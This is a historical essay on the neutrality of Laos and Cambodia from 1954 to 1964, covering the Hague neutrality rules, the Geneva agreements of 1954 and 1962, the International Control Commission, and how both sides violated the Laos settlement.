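# The Neutrality of Laos and Cambodia in the Indochina Wars

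## Neutrality in law and the position of Laos and Cambodia in 1954

Laos and Cambodia, on Vietnam's western border, were both kingdoms when France gave up its empire in Indochina in the mid-1950s. Both claimed neutrality in the war that followed between communist North Vietnam and American-backed South Vietnam. Cambodia's ruler, Norodom Sihanouk, declared his country neutral, and in 1962 an international conference agreed on the neutrality of Laos. The war spread to both countries anyway. American aircraft dropped about two million tons of bombs on Laos and around 500,000 tons on Cambodia, according to *Making More Enemies than We Kill?* (Owen and Kiernan, 2015). The United States had dropped 1.6 million tons in Europe and about 500,000 in the Pacific during the Second World War, so Laos alone was hit with nearly as much as both theatres together. Owen and Kiernan published a figure of 2.7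 million tons for Cambodia in 2006, which still circulates, but they withdrew it in 2010 after another researcher found an error in the Pentagon's data. In 1975 communist movements took power in both countries.

### Four terms

Neutrality in the strict sense is the legal position of a state that takes no part in a war. A neutral state has rights against the belligerents (the parties fighting the war) and duties towards them. A state can be neutral in a particular war without a neutrality treaty, as the Netherlands was from 1914 to 1918.

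Neutralization is permanent neutrality set up by a treaty in which other states promise to respect it. Switzerland in 1815 and Belgium in 1839 are the standard examples. According to *Neutrality Engaged Credible and Useful* (2024), neutrality since the Cold War has come to involve joining no military alliance, having no foreign troops on the state's soil and staying out of foreign wars. Black and Falk (2015), in *Neutralization and World Politics*, treat neutralization as a way to restrain the use of power in places over which larger states compete. A state that makes the stronger promise to defend a country's neutrality, rather than only respect it, is called a guarantor, and Belgium had guarantors.

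Non-alignment is a policy of joining neither Cold War bloc. India followed it under Jawaharlal Nehru, and from 1950 refused to recognise either of the rival Vietnamese governments. A government can adopt or drop the policy on its own, and doing so places no obligations on other states. The term "buffer state" describes a country's position and has no legal content. It refers to a weaker country between two rivals who each prefer its independence to the other's control of it, as Siam (now Thailand) was between British Burma and French Indochina.

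These categories overlap, and politicians of the period used the words loosely. A country could be non-aligned in peacetime and still hope for the legal protection of a neutral once its neighbours were at war.

### The Hague rules and the weak neutral

The basic rules of neutrality in land war are in the 1907 Hague *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons*. Article 1 makes the territory of neutral powers inviolable, and Article 2 forbids belligerents to move troops, munitions or supplies across it. Under Article 5, the neutral power "must not allow" such movements on its territory. If it receives belligerent troops, it must intern them (Article 11). Under Article 10, resisting a violation of neutrality, even by force, is not a hostile act, so the intruder cannot treat it as an entry into the war.

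The convention does not require a neutral to cut off all trade with the belligerents. Under Article 7, a neutral need not stop the export or transit of arms on their behalf, though Article 9 requires it to apply any restriction equally to both sides. However, a neutral may not allow a belligerent's own convoys to use its roads.

Under Article 20 of the *Hague Convention (V) Respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907), the convention applies only between its parties, and only if every belligerent is one of them. Refworld, the document library of the UN refugee agency, notes in its comment on the convention that the Hague texts on neutrality largely restated existing law. Such customary law binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, so the rules are harder to escape than Article 20 alone would suggest.

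The more serious difficulty is that the same convoy breaches both Article 2 and Article 5. The belligerent violates the neutral's rights by sending it, and the neutral fails in its own duty by letting it pass. A state too weak to stop the convoy is still in breach, because Article 5 makes no allowance for a government that tries and fails. The convention also has no rule on what the other belligerent may do when its enemy is using neutral territory and the neutral cannot prevent it. It can therefore be argued that the injured belligerent may enter the territory and stop the enemy itself. The United States made this argument when it entered Cambodia in 1970.

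The right to resist under Article 10 is of little use to a neutral government whose army is too weak to exercise it. Calling in the other belligerent does not solve the problem, because the neutral has the same duty to keep that belligerent's troops out. A government in this position can fight a war it will lose, take a side, or ignore the violation and hope that nobody objects.

Benson, in *The Unraveling of the 1962 Geneva Accord*, recounts that in September 1961 the American diplomat Averell Harriman told Souvanna Phouma, the Lao neutralist leader, that a major American interest was Lao help in closing the routes into South Vietnam. Souvanna Phouma replied that once Laos was neutral, no one would cross it from north to south. He admitted that the Lao communists were sympathetic to such traffic, and he did not explain how he would stop it. His answer correctly stated a neutral's duty, but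 he had no means of carrying it out.

### The parties and the ground

Vietnam had two governments in 1954. Ho Chi Minh led the communist Democratic Republic of Vietnam, or North Vietnam. Its forces, the Viet Minh, had fought France since 1946 and won the decisive battle of Dien Bien Phu on 7 May 1954. The French-backed State of Vietnam in the south soon became the Republic of Vietnam, or South Vietnam, under Ngo Dinh Diem. China and the Soviet Union supported the North. The United States had helped pay for the French war and now became the South's main backer. Thailand, which faces Laos across the Mekong River, sided with the Americans.

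In Laos, the Royal Lao Government was the recognised authority, and Souvanna Phouma led it from 1962. The Pathet Lao, the Lao communist movement, opposed it and depended on North Vietnam. Sihanouk was the dominant figure in Cambodia. He was king in 1954 and abdicated the next year to go into politics. In 1954, Cambodia's communists were part of the Khmer Issarak, the guerrilla resistance to France, and fought alongside the Viet Minh.

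Geography made neutrality harder for both countries than almost anywhere else in the region. Vietnam is a long, thin country on the South China Sea, and the 1954 settlement divided it at the 17th parallel, close to its narrowest part. The direct road south crossed that line on a narrow strip of land between the coast and the mountains, where defenders knew to look. Naval patrols could watch the sea route. Laos, however, lies west of the mountains and runs alongside Vietnam from the Chinese border to a point far south of the parallel. From there, Cambodia's border with Vietnam continues to the Gulf of Thailand, passing close to Saigon, the southern capital.

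A column could therefore go west from North Vietnam into Laos, turn south through the mountains and re-enter Vietnam below the parallel wherever it chose. It could also continue into Cambodia and come out near Saigon or the Mekong Delta. South Vietnam's entire western border was with Laos and Cambodia. The network of roads and paths that North Vietnam built through this territory became known as the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

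While fighting France, the Viet Minh had learned the value of the terrain in Laos. They had captured the Lao province of Sam Neua and parts of Phongsaly and Xieng Khouang. The corridor through northern and eastern Laos connected their bases in the far north of Vietnam with the areas they held in the centre. If North Vietnam had stopped using Laos, it would have given up an advantage it already had.

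### What Geneva gave each country

The Geneva Conference began its talks on Indochina the day after Dien Bien Phu fell and ended them on 21 July 1954. Nine delegations took part: Cambodia, Laos, both Vietnamese governments, France, Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and China.

China pressed hardest for a neutral Indochina, for its own security. Wang (2017), in *Neutralizing Indochina*, argues from Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese documents that Beijing feared direct American intervention on its southwestern flank and saw neutral states there as a way to prevent it. In mid-June the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, proposed that Laos and Cambodia could count as neutral if they had no foreign bases. He then promised Nehru in Delhi that China's Vietnamese allies would not try to make all of Indochina communist. According to *Neutralization of Indochina*, an entry in the Université du Québec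 à Montréal (UQAM) dictionary of the war, Zhou told Ho Chi Minh in early July that China would back revolution in Vietnam but was scaling down its support for revolution in Laos and Cambodia, and the Vietnamese agreed.

Accounts differ on how far North Vietnam's leaders agreed under pressure. Wang finds that the communist governments worked together, since North Vietnam's leaders shared the fear of American intervention. Drawing on the historian Pierre Asselin, Thomas adds in *The Geneva Conference of 1954* that they faced growing calls at home to end the war. They had nevertheless asked for much more. France refused an early Viet Minh proposal to partition all three countries temporarily and put the northern part of each under Viet Minh or friendly administration. Thomas also reports that the neutralization of Cambodia, and probably of Laos, dismayed Vietnamese party officials, because a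 communist Indochina had been a party goal since the early 1930s. North Vietnam accepted limits in Laos and Cambodia largely to keep American forces away, a reason that would no longer hold if those forces came anyway.

Laos and Cambodia got different terms. A French general signed the *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Laos* (1954) for one side, and Ta Quang Buu, a North Vietnamese vice-minister of defence, signed for the other on behalf of both the Pathet Lao and his own army. No Lao signed it. French and Viet Minh forces were to leave within 120 days, but France could keep up to 1,500 men to train the Lao army and up to 3,500 more at two military posts. The agreement also banned new bases and fresh troops from abroad, and limited imported arms to specified quantities needed for defence.

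Article 14 did lasting damage to Laos's neutrality. "Pending a political settlement", the Pathet Lao's fighting units were to gather in the provinces of Phongsaly and Sam Neua, with a corridor between them along the Vietnamese frontier. Both provinces border North Vietnam, the movement's supplier. Country Studies' *The First Coalition* recounts that two Pathet Lao representatives travelled to Geneva on Viet Minh passports in the hope of a seat, but the conference did not recognise them. The movement still gained territory, and the agreement left open who governed it. According to UQAM's *Geneva Accords, Laos (1954)*, the Royal Lao Government believed it had the right to resume administering the provinces, while the Pathet Lao, with North Vietnamese backing, came to reject that reading. A state can hardly perform the duty in Article 5 of the Hague convention if it does not control its own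 border provinces, and these two bordered the belligerent most likely to cross.

Cambodia did better, partly because its delegation was stubborn. General Nhiek Tioulong signed the *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Cambodia* (1954) for his own country's army. Country Studies' *The Geneva Conference* records that North Vietnam had tried and failed to get a seat for the communist-led resistance government. The agreement gave the resistance no zone, so Cambodia remained a single territory under one government. Resistance fighters had to demobilise on the spot within thirty days, in return for a ban on reprisals and a promise of full political rights, and foreign forces had ninety days to leave. In October, some 2,400 North Vietnamese troops and 1,000 Khmer Issarak withdrew to North Vietnam, according to UQAM's *Geneva Accords, Cambodia (1954)*.

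Nhiek Tioulong had nearly prevented the signing by insisting on Cambodia's right to foreign military ties, and the compromise that satisfied him left broad exceptions. Cambodia would join no alliance "not in conformity with the principles of the Charter of the United Nations", which allowed alliances that did conform. It would accept no obligation to host foreign bases "as long as its security is not threatened", but no outside party was given the power to judge whether it was. Cambodia could still seek arms and instructors for the effective defence of its territory.

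Neither agreement calls the country neutral or gives it that legal status, but both restrict alliances, bases and weapons, which is much of what neutrality requires. In *The Final Declaration on Indochina* (1954) the conference members agreed to respect the sovereignty and territorial integrity of all three countries and to stay out of their internal affairs, but none agreed to defend them. If trouble arose, the members would "consult one another". The United States only took note of the accords. It then sponsored the South East Asia Treaty Organization, an anti-communist alliance that UQAM's entry on neutralization interprets largely as a challenge to Zhou's plan. Thailand joined, which left Laos between a member of an American alliance and North Vietnam.

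### The International Control Commission

The conference created the International Control Commission (ICC) to supervise the agreements, which call it the International Commission for Supervision and Control. Each of the three countries had its own commission, with members from India, Canada and Poland and an Indian chairman. The conference deliberately put a non-aligned state in charge alongside one member from each Cold War camp. Gadkar Wilcox credits the Indian diplomat Krishna Menon with securing the chairmanship and sees it as a chance for India to show what its own foreign policy could achieve.

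The commission had inspectors but no troops. Its fixed teams were stationed in named towns, including Tchepone in southern Laos, which later became a hub of the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Its mobile teams could move freely in the border regions but needed the consent of the local military command elsewhere. The parties themselves were responsible for carrying out the agreements.

If the team at Tchepone had come across a North Vietnamese battalion marching south, it would have reported to the commission in Vientiane, the Lao capital. The commission decided ordinary matters by majority, but decisions on violations of the country's integrity by foreign armed forces, the kind of breach that mattered most to a neutral, had to be unanimous. Poland, a communist state, could therefore block a finding against North Vietnam, just as Canada could block one against the West. Without unanimity, the commission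 would have sent a majority report and one or more minority reports to the members of the Geneva Conference, whose only commitment at that point was to consult.

The ICC did useful work where the parties had already decided to comply. It helped with the October withdrawals from Cambodia. Most French and North Vietnamese troops had left Laos by mid-November 1954, but the commission complained that neither side there cooperated enough for it to check the withdrawals properly. Benson calls the commission largely ineffective in Laos, where it stopped operating in 1958.

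## The 1962 agreement on Laos and its breakdown, 1961–1964

### Why Washington and Moscow came to want a neutral Laos

After 1954 the United States tried to hold Laos against the communists without openly breaking the Geneva settlement. The settlement allowed only the French to keep a military mission there, so Washington placed a "Program Evaluation Office" inside its economic aid mission and used it to secretly arm and train the royal army, as Ahern recounts in *Undercover Armies* (2006), a history written for the CIA. The CIA also searched the Lao elite for nationalists who could win popular support and would still take American advice. If the plan worked, a friendly government would hold the Mekong valley and the communists would have only the northern mountains.

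The army stayed weak, which Ahern blames on lethargic officers from the old colonial elite. Benson quotes Douglas Blaufarb, who later ran the CIA station in Vientiane, on a deeper problem: Laos was "hardly a country except in the legal sense". On 9 August 1960 the army's best battalion mutinied under a paratroop captain, Kong Le, who wanted Laos out of the Cold War. The coup gave Souvanna Phouma and the neutralists an armed force of their own. Phoumi Nosavan, a rightist general with American backing, drove Kong Le out of Vientiane in December. Kong Le retreated to the Plain of Jars, a plateau in north-central Laos, and allied with the Pathet Lao.

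Soviet aircraft began supplying the new allies through North Vietnam that month. Burchett's *The Furtive War*, which is sympathetic to the Pathet Lao, describes the airlift as a response to a Thai blockade of food and oil. Benson says it delivered weapons as well as supplies. Both accounts can be right, because the blockade began while Souvanna Phouma's side still held Vientiane and the flights continued for two years after it lost the city. In January 1961 North Vietnamese and Pathet Lao troops counterattacked. Country Studies' *The Second Coalition* reports that by mid-March they held central Laos and a long stretch of the road between Vientiane and the royal capital, Luang Prabang.

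The day before taking office, John F. Kennedy asked the outgoing president, Dwight Eisenhower, for advice on Laos. Ahern notes that the participants later disagreed about what Eisenhower had said. Kennedy and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, remembered him favouring military intervention, but Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defence, wrote days afterwards that Eisenhower had advised against acting alone. Neither course was attractive, because an invasion would have needed long supply lines over hostile terrain and the army it was meant to rescue was losing. For Washington, a neutral Laos was better than the likely result of continued fighting.

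The Soviet Union preferred to settle in Laos although its side was winning. *Short-Run Outlook for the Laotian Coalition Government* (1962), an American intelligence estimate, inferred that the communist governments wanted to avoid a large war with the United States and expected to gain Laos gradually anyway. The Soviet Union also wanted better relations with the United States. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, met in Vienna in June 1961 and agreed that Laos should not bring their countries into conflict. A year later Harriman (1962), in *Telegram From the Delegation to the Conference on Laos*, reported a personal message in which Khrushchev attached "decisive significance" to the settlement for cooperation between the two governments. North Vietnam, which unlike the Soviet Union had an army in Laos, had no comparable interest in good relations with the United States.

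### Three princes and a coalition

A cease-fire took effect on 3 May 1961, and a fourteen-nation conference opened in Geneva later that month, with Britain and the Soviet Union as co-chairmen. Laos had three delegations because it had three rival factions, each headed by a prince. Boun Oum led the rightists in name, while Phoumi Nosavan commanded their army. Souvanna Phouma led the neutralists. His half-brother Souphanouvong was the public leader of the Pathet Lao, although according to the 1962 estimate, lesser-known communists such as Kaysone Phomvihan held the real power.

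The princes met in Zurich and on 22 June 1961 agreed in principle to form a joint government and a single national army, to have foreign troops leave, and to refuse the protection of any military alliance. They needed another year to agree on who would hold which ministry. Phoumi was the main obstacle. He distrusted Souvanna Phouma and assumed that the Americans would support him whatever he did. In March 1962 Harriman, Kennedy's negotiator, went to Vientiane to tell him that they would not. Harriman reported that he had answered every question patiently, but one of the Lao present later claimed that Harriman had shouted that they would all be killed.

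Phoumi then reinforced Nam Tha, a northwestern town of no strategic importance, against American advice. Communist forces attacked on 6 May 1962, and his 4,500 defenders, who outnumbered them, fled towards the Mekong. Kennedy sent marines and aircraft to Thailand as a warning to the communists but did not rescue Phoumi, who gave in and accepted a coalition in June. It took office on 23 June. According to Country Studies, the cabinet had seven neutralists, four rightists, four members of the Pathet Lao and four people of no party.

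The voting rule mattered more than the number of seats. The princes had agreed that government decisions would need the consent of all three factions, so Phoumi and Souphanouvong each had a veto. Each faction also kept its own army and continued to administer the territory it held. Phoumi's army had 64,000 men on paper.

### What the signatories promised

The conference members signed two documents on 23 July 1962, the Declaration on the Neutrality of Laos and a Protocol to it. The Declaration contains the political promises, and the Protocol sets out how foreign troops were to leave and who would verify their withdrawal. The United States signed, which it had not done in 1954.

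The Declaration incorporates a statement that the Royal Lao Government had issued on 9 July. Laos promised in the statement not to join any military alliance, allow foreign bases or let any country use its territory for military purposes. It also promised not to recognise the protection of "any alliance or military coalition, including SEATO". SEATO, the South East Asia Treaty Organization, had extended its protection to Laos in 1954 without making it a member. Laos thus gave up the nearest thing it had to an outside promise of defence, and the new agreement provided no guarantor in its place.

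The other thirteen governments promised in paragraph 1 to respect the neutrality of Laos. Paragraph 2 lists what this meant in practice:

- They would not use force against Laos or interfere in its internal affairs, and they would attach no political conditions to aid.
- They would not draw Laos into an alliance, and they would respect its refusal of SEATO protection.
- They would not bring in foreign troops or military personnel "in any form whatsoever", or connive at anyone else doing so.
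- They would not set up foreign bases or other military installations.
- They would not use Lao territory to interfere in other countries, or use any other country's territory to interfere in Laos.

The last of these promises covered the Ho Chi Minh Trail, although the text does not mention the Trail or North Vietnam. North Vietnam considered Vietnam a single country, so it could deny that sending men to the south was interference in another state. That argument was weaker against the Lao government's own statement, which ruled out any foreign military use of Lao territory. The same promise made it unlawful for the United States to run a covert war in Laos from Thailand.

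Article 1 of the Protocol defined foreign military personnel broadly, including advisers, instructors, technicians and civilians who helped supply or maintain weapons. Article 2 required all foreign forces to leave within thirty days of the ICC reporting that its inspectors were at every exit point. The Lao government had thirty days to choose those points and the inspectors had another fifteen to reach them, which brought the withdrawal deadline to 7 October. Article 4 banned any new foreign forces. Article 5 made an exception for a limited number of French instructors, and Article 6 banned arms imports except those the Lao government considered necessary for national defence.

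### How a violation could go unpunished

If a state violated Lao neutrality, the signatories had only to consult, as in 1954. Paragraph 4 of the Declaration required them to discuss with the Lao government and each other any measures that "might prove to be necessary". The Protocol made Britain and the Soviet Union responsible for supervising the agreement but gave them no means of enforcing it.

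Inspection depended on Lao consent. Article 15 allowed the ICC to investigate at the Royal Lao Government's request or, "acting with the concurrence" of that government, on its own initiative. The phrase could mean that the government had consented in advance or that it had to consent to each investigation. Under the second reading, Souphanouvong could use his cabinet veto to stop an inquiry into his own allies. The American delegation saw the difficulty. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the delegation filed a history of how the conference had negotiated the phrase, along with secret memoranda, with Canadian, French and British agreement, on how to interpret the commission's powers and voting rules.

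Article 14 kept the main weakness of the 1954 voting rules, which let India, Canada or Poland block a finding alone. The ICC could open and conduct an investigation by majority vote, but it had to be unanimous to make any recommendation or to decide that someone had broken the rules on withdrawal, foreign troops, arms or the cease-fire.

Forrestal (1962), in *Memorandum From Michael V. Forrestal of the National Security Council Staff*, explained to Kennedy's security adviser how a complaint about North Vietnamese troops would proceed. The Americans had given their evidence to Phoumi, who would ask the Lao cabinet to request an investigation, though Forrestal thought it unlikely to do so. If Souphanouvong's ministers blocked the request, the Canadian commissioner would propose an investigation, and there was reason to think India would vote with Canada. The Pathet Lao might then refuse to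 let the inspectors in, in which case the ICC would report the refusal to the co-chairmen and the matter would go back to Khrushchev. "All this takes time," Forrestal wrote, "but that is what we have really bought in Geneva."

Harriman was counting on Khrushchev to restrain North Vietnam. He and his deputy also reached an informal understanding with the Soviet negotiator, Georgi Pushkin. According to Gale's *Records of the U.S. State Department*, Moscow would not feel compelled to respond to American activities in Laos as long as they did not technically violate the Protocol. This understanding reduced the danger of a clash between the United States and the Soviet Union, but it did not bind North Vietnam, and it gave Washington a reason to hide whatever it did in Laos.

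### The withdrawal that mostly did not happen

On 21 July, two days before the signing, Harriman asked the North Vietnamese foreign minister, Ung Van Khiem, whether Hanoi would withdraw its military personnel, as the United States intended to do. Khiem said his government would comply with all the provisions. When Harriman pressed him, he admitted that North Vietnam had trainers and specialists in Laos but evaded the question of whether it had military units there. Ahern puts the North Vietnamese force in Laos at about 9,000 men.

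The United States also had forces in Laos to hide. Since early 1961 the CIA had been arming the Hmong, a mountain people of northern Laos, under an officer named Vang Pao. It had smaller programmes among other groups in the centre, the northwest and the south. When the princes agreed on a coalition, the CIA stopped these units' offensive operations but tried to keep them organised, partly so that they could report whether the North Vietnamese left. At a meeting in mid-June, Vang Pao told his commanders that they would keep their weapons. If they had to hand any over to the ICC, the Americans would provide obsolete ones for the purpose.

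As the conference members signed, North Vietnamese troops attacked a command post of the irregulars in central Laos, scattering at least one unit and capturing weapons intended for new recruits. The American ambassador, Leonard Unger, was then allowing flights of rice but not arms. On 18 August the North Vietnamese attacked a Hmong base at Phou Koup in the northeast. They tempted the inexperienced defenders into using up their mortar and rocket ammunition, then made a frontal assault. Washington approved an ammunition drop within hours. Harriman cabled that "our conscience is clear" because the enemy was attacking illegally, but the CIA still wanted to conceal the delivery from the ICC. Afterwards, Unger could authorise single flights to units in danger of being overrun.

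The official American withdrawal was public. On 17 September NZPA-Reuter's *N.Z. Troops On Way Home* reported that the 800-man advisory group had begun to leave and that the inspectors had checked out the first 36. By 26 September the inspectors had seen 15 North Vietnamese leave. Histories usually give a final total of about 40. *Leaning Toward Laos* gives a slightly larger figure, two or three platoons, and adds that several thousand men stayed, and some of them put on Pathet Lao uniforms.

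Nobody knows exactly how many North Vietnamese stayed. According to the September estimate, some had left covertly, "substantial numbers" remained, and Hanoi would probably move other units just across the border, from where they could quickly return. Benson cites a figure of about 5,000 for May 1963. Compared with the 9,000 of the previous summer, this might indicate a partial withdrawal, but the two figures are separate estimates of a force that was concealing its presence. By any of these figures, only a tiny fraction of the force left through the checkpoints.

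The American withdrawal was also incomplete. Harriman wanted almost all CIA field officers out by the deadline, but the agency left a small team at Long Tieng, Vang Pao's headquarters. One officer acted as liaison with Vang Pao, and a more senior colleague ran the air operation and trained the Hmong. Advisers from the Thai police also stayed with the irregulars. Most other American operations moved to Udorn in Thailand, some forty miles south of Vientiane. The Americans and Thais who stayed in Laos were far fewer than the North Vietnamese, but Article 2 applied regardless of number.

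Even Britain, which shared responsibility for supervising the agreement, may have breached it. *The British Royal Air Force* (Roberts, 2018) finds evidence of secret British flights over Laos in the second half of 1962, in support of new American efforts to close the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Any flights after 23 July, when Britain signed the agreement, would be hard to reconcile with its terms.

By October 1962 Laos was in effect partitioned. North Vietnam and the Pathet Lao held the northern mountains and the Trail, and the Royal Lao Government held the Mekong valley. Ahern could not establish whether the American negotiators understood that they had conceded a land route into South Vietnam. American intelligence agencies certainly understood it two months after the signing. In their September estimate, they judged that Souvanna Phouma almost certainly could not stop the traffic through the south,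 and that an unacknowledged partition would probably suit everyone for the time being.

### The neutralists split

Supplies caused the first open strain on the agreement. Kong Le's troops shared an airfield on the Plain of Jars with the Pathet Lao and had depended on the Soviet airlift, which ended by December 1962. The Pathet Lao had begun to restrict the supplies reaching his troops. In late September Kong Le asked Unger for humanitarian aid. Souvanna Phouma had already requested American military aid for the rightist army, and on 20 November he asked for similar help for the neutralists.

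Article 6 allowed arms that the Lao government considered necessary, so Souvanna Phouma's letters gave the American deliveries some legal cover. However, Benson reports doubt over whether Souphanouvong had endorsed the September request, and because government decisions required unanimity, a letter from the prime minister did not necessarily have the government's approval. To manage the aid, the Americans set up a Requirements Office within their civilian aid mission and staffed it largely with retired military men. The ban on foreign military personnel still applied to these men, because Article 1 included foreign civilians who supplied war material in that category.

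On 27 November ground fire brought down an American-chartered C-123 transport as it was about to land with non-military supplies for Kong Le. Ahern says that two pilots died, while the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives records a crew of three, all killed. The aircraft belonged to Air America, a CIA-owned airline, but it was carrying the supplies at Souvanna Phouma's request and had clearance to land. Benson thinks that Deuan Sounnalath, a neutralist colonel who had gone over to the Pathet Lao, was most likely responsible. Two days later Kennedy complained about the incident to Anastas Mikoyan, a Soviet deputy premier, and added that the North Vietnamese had not left Laos. Kennedy said that the Soviet Union was not meeting its obligations, which Mikoyan denied.

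Kong Le broke with the Pathet Lao, but Deuan's men, who called themselves the Patriotic Neutralists, stayed on its side. On 5 January 1963 another American-chartered aircraft was lost while dropping rice to a government village in the northwest. Ten days later Souphanouvong protested to his half-brother that the coalition had never authorised such flights to anti-communist outposts. He asked that the ICC supervise the flights or that the aircraft leave the country.

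A series of killings then began. On 12 February an assassin murdered Colonel Kettsana Vongsouvan, Kong Le's closest aide and an increasingly outspoken critic of the Pathet Lao. Deuan's faction was again probably responsible. On 1 April a bodyguard shot dead the foreign minister, Quinim Pholsena, a neutralist who leaned towards the Pathet Lao, probably in revenge. Two days later one of Kong Le's intelligence officers was found dead.

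The Pathet Lao ministers left Vientiane, saying it was no longer safe for them. They had some reason to think so, since Phoumi's forces controlled the city and one of their few allies in the cabinet had just died there. Souvanna Phouma kept them on the list of ministers and appointed others to act for them. He continued to invite them back, but after April 1963 one of the three sides no longer took part in his coalition.

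On 6 April Deuan's troops and the Pathet Lao attacked Kong Le and drove him westward across the Plain of Jars. The Pathet Lao called the fighting a quarrel among neutralists. That was partly true, but according to reports at the time, North Vietnamese troops also took part. Three new North Vietnamese battalions soon joined the one already in the province. Vang Pao's Hmong appeared on the heights above the attackers, which helped Kong Le save most of his force. On 10 April Kennedy authorised covert military supplies for both Kong Le and Vang Pao.

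### The ICC and the co-chairmen

The ICC was supposed to investigate events like the April fighting, but it could reach very little of the evidence. The 1961 cease-fire had never marked the boundary between the two sides, so the commission had no agreed line for judging whether either side had advanced. The Pathet Lao required prior approval for any visit to its territory and severely restricted the visits it approved. According to the histories that Benson draws on, Poland's delegate blocked permanent inspection teams on the Plain of Jars and at other places where rival garrisons stood close together. On 3 May 1963 Pathet Lao troops fired on two ICC helicopters as they landed on the Plain, though the Pathet Lao blamed the neutralists.

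Souvanna Phouma did not press the commission because he had agreed with North Vietnam not to acknowledge its troops in Laos, in return for their withdrawal after the conference. He kept to this for almost a year, so the one government with a clear right to request an inspection stayed quiet about the main violation. In June 1963 he publicly accused North Vietnam of leading the attacks on the Plain and stopped paying government funds to the Pathet Lao. By then Kong Le had lost most of the ground that an early investigation might have protected.

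Washington also hoped that Moscow would put pressure on Hanoi. By September 1961, according to a cable in *September-November 1961*, the State Department had noticed that a Soviet statement on foreign troops in Laos included no means of verifying their departure. On 26 April 1963 Khrushchev told Harriman that Moscow could not influence the communist signatories or enforce their obligations. The historian Arthur Dommen, whom Benson cites, dates the end of the co-chairmen's effective role to that conversation. Khrushchev may have understated his influence, but the aid flights had ended, and the Soviet Union, which was competing with China for North Vietnam's friendship, had little to gain by confronting Hanoi over Laos.

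### From covert aid to air strikes

Kennedy decided in June 1963 that the communists had gone too far. On 19 June he approved modest increases in the royal, neutralist and Hmong forces and some steps that went slightly beyond the Geneva limits, including more guerrilla units, more Thai police advisers and South Vietnamese special forces operations in southern Laos. From August the Lao air force received six T-28s, propeller-driven training aircraft that could carry bombs. Washington kept control of their use and for the moment refused to allow bombing of the main road from North Vietnam to the Plain.

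The rightists also took the offensive. In November 1963 royal and neutralist troops advanced in central Laos towards one of North Vietnam's supply routes. The North Vietnamese and Pathet Lao counterattacked and retook the whole area by the end of January. Dommen sees the counterattack as an effort to clear a road for the war in South Vietnam, where the overthrow and murder of President Diem in November had given the insurgency an opportunity. The agreement on Laos was increasingly vulnerable to events in Vietnam.

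Souvanna Phouma travelled to Beijing and Hanoi in April 1964 to ask for help in restoring the coalition. Zhou Enlai suggested separating the problem of Laos from that of Vietnam. In Hanoi the army commander, Vo Nguyen Giap, told him that North Vietnam could not tolerate any troops on the Plain of Jars except the Pathet Lao's. Talks among the three Lao factions on 17 and 18 April failed, and Souvanna Phouma told an American diplomat that he intended to resign.

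Early on 19 April two rightist generals, Siho Lamphouthacoul and Kouprasith Abhay, seized Vientiane and arrested Souvanna Phouma. The United States had spent years arming the rightists, but it now needed Souvanna, whose government was the legal basis for American aid and the only one that both blocs had accepted. Under American pressure and the threat of losing aid, the generals restored him within days, but with much less freedom of action. On 2 May he announced a merger of the neutralist and rightist armies. The Pathet Lao called such changes illegal without the consent of all three factions, and on 3 June Souphanouvong declared that he no longer recognised Souvanna, his half-brother, as prime minister of the coalition.

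The communists had meanwhile renewed their attack. They struck Kong Le on 27 April and had driven him off the Plain by the end of May, with North Vietnamese troops playing a decisive part. The American response crossed one line after another in about three weeks:

| Date in 1964 | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 May | Unger releases bombs to the Lao air force, whose T-28s strike the Plain the same day |
| 19 May | US Air Force jets fly the first "Yankee Team" reconnaissance mission, over southern Laos |
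| 21 May | Navy jets from aircraft carriers begin reconnaissance over the Plain |
| 25–26 May | American civilian pilots, whom the CIA and Air America had recruited, bomb targets on and around the Plain in T-28s |
| 6–7 June | Ground fire brings down two Navy jets; both pilots are later rescued |
| 9 June | Eight US Air Force F-100 jets attack an anti-aircraft position at Xieng Khouangville |

Souvanna Phouma welcomed the T-28s and wanted to use them to "really punish" the Pathet Lao and the North Vietnamese. He was more reluctant about the jets, and at first refused the reconnaissance flights because the communists would call them direct intervention. Washington told Unger that it might go ahead without Souvanna's consent. The State Department later said that Souvanna had approved the flights on 18 May, but Unger recalled that he had condoned them without ever really supporting them.

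Souvanna Phouma's consent could not have made the flights lawful under the agreement. Paragraph 2 banned foreign military personnel in any form, and Laos had itself promised not to admit them. His consent did give Washington a political defence, but it worked only as long as nobody spoke about it. When the State Department revealed that armed aircraft were escorting the reconnaissance jets, he summoned Unger and complained. He said that North Vietnam did not announce its troops in Laos and that the Americans should likewise "act in silence and deny the facts". The much larger air campaigns that followed began with the same silence and denial.

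### Who broke the agreement first

The United States argued that it had withdrawn its advisers while North Vietnam had kept its army in place, so whatever Washington did afterwards was a response. Benson accepts the first part of this argument, writing that only the United States and the Soviet Union complied with the withdrawal terms. Harriman's colleague Roger Hilsman remembered that Harriman had wanted an "absolutely clean" American record, so that the communists would bear the blame if the settlement failed.

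North Vietnam, China and the Pathet Lao blamed American intervention for the agreement's breakdown. The Pathet Lao complained that American aircraft were dropping men and munitions behind its lines without the coalition's permission. In April 1963 Hanoi and Beijing warned that American "intervention" could restart the civil war. A year later the communists also blamed the rightist coup and the merger of the armies, which in their view had destroyed the government that the 1962 agreement was meant to protect.

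The dates do not support the communist version of the sequence. The first violations on record are the North Vietnamese attacks of 23 July and 18 August 1962, and the first ammunition drop that Ahern describes came after the second attack. The evidence for those attacks is American, much of it from CIA records, but the evidence that North Vietnam failed to withdraw does not depend on it. Hanoi had until 7 October to remove thousands of men, and the ICC saw only a few dozen leave. The coup and the merger came a year and a half after that deadline, and a year after the Pathet Lao ministers left Vientiane.

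The complaint about the flights was nevertheless true. The CIA supplied a secret army inside Laos, hid the deliveries from the inspectors and kept officers with the army after the deadline. The decision to preserve that army was made in June 1962, before North Vietnam had broken any commitment, because Hanoi was expected to cheat. Washington could reasonably describe the ammunition it sent in August as a response to attacks, but not this earlier decision.

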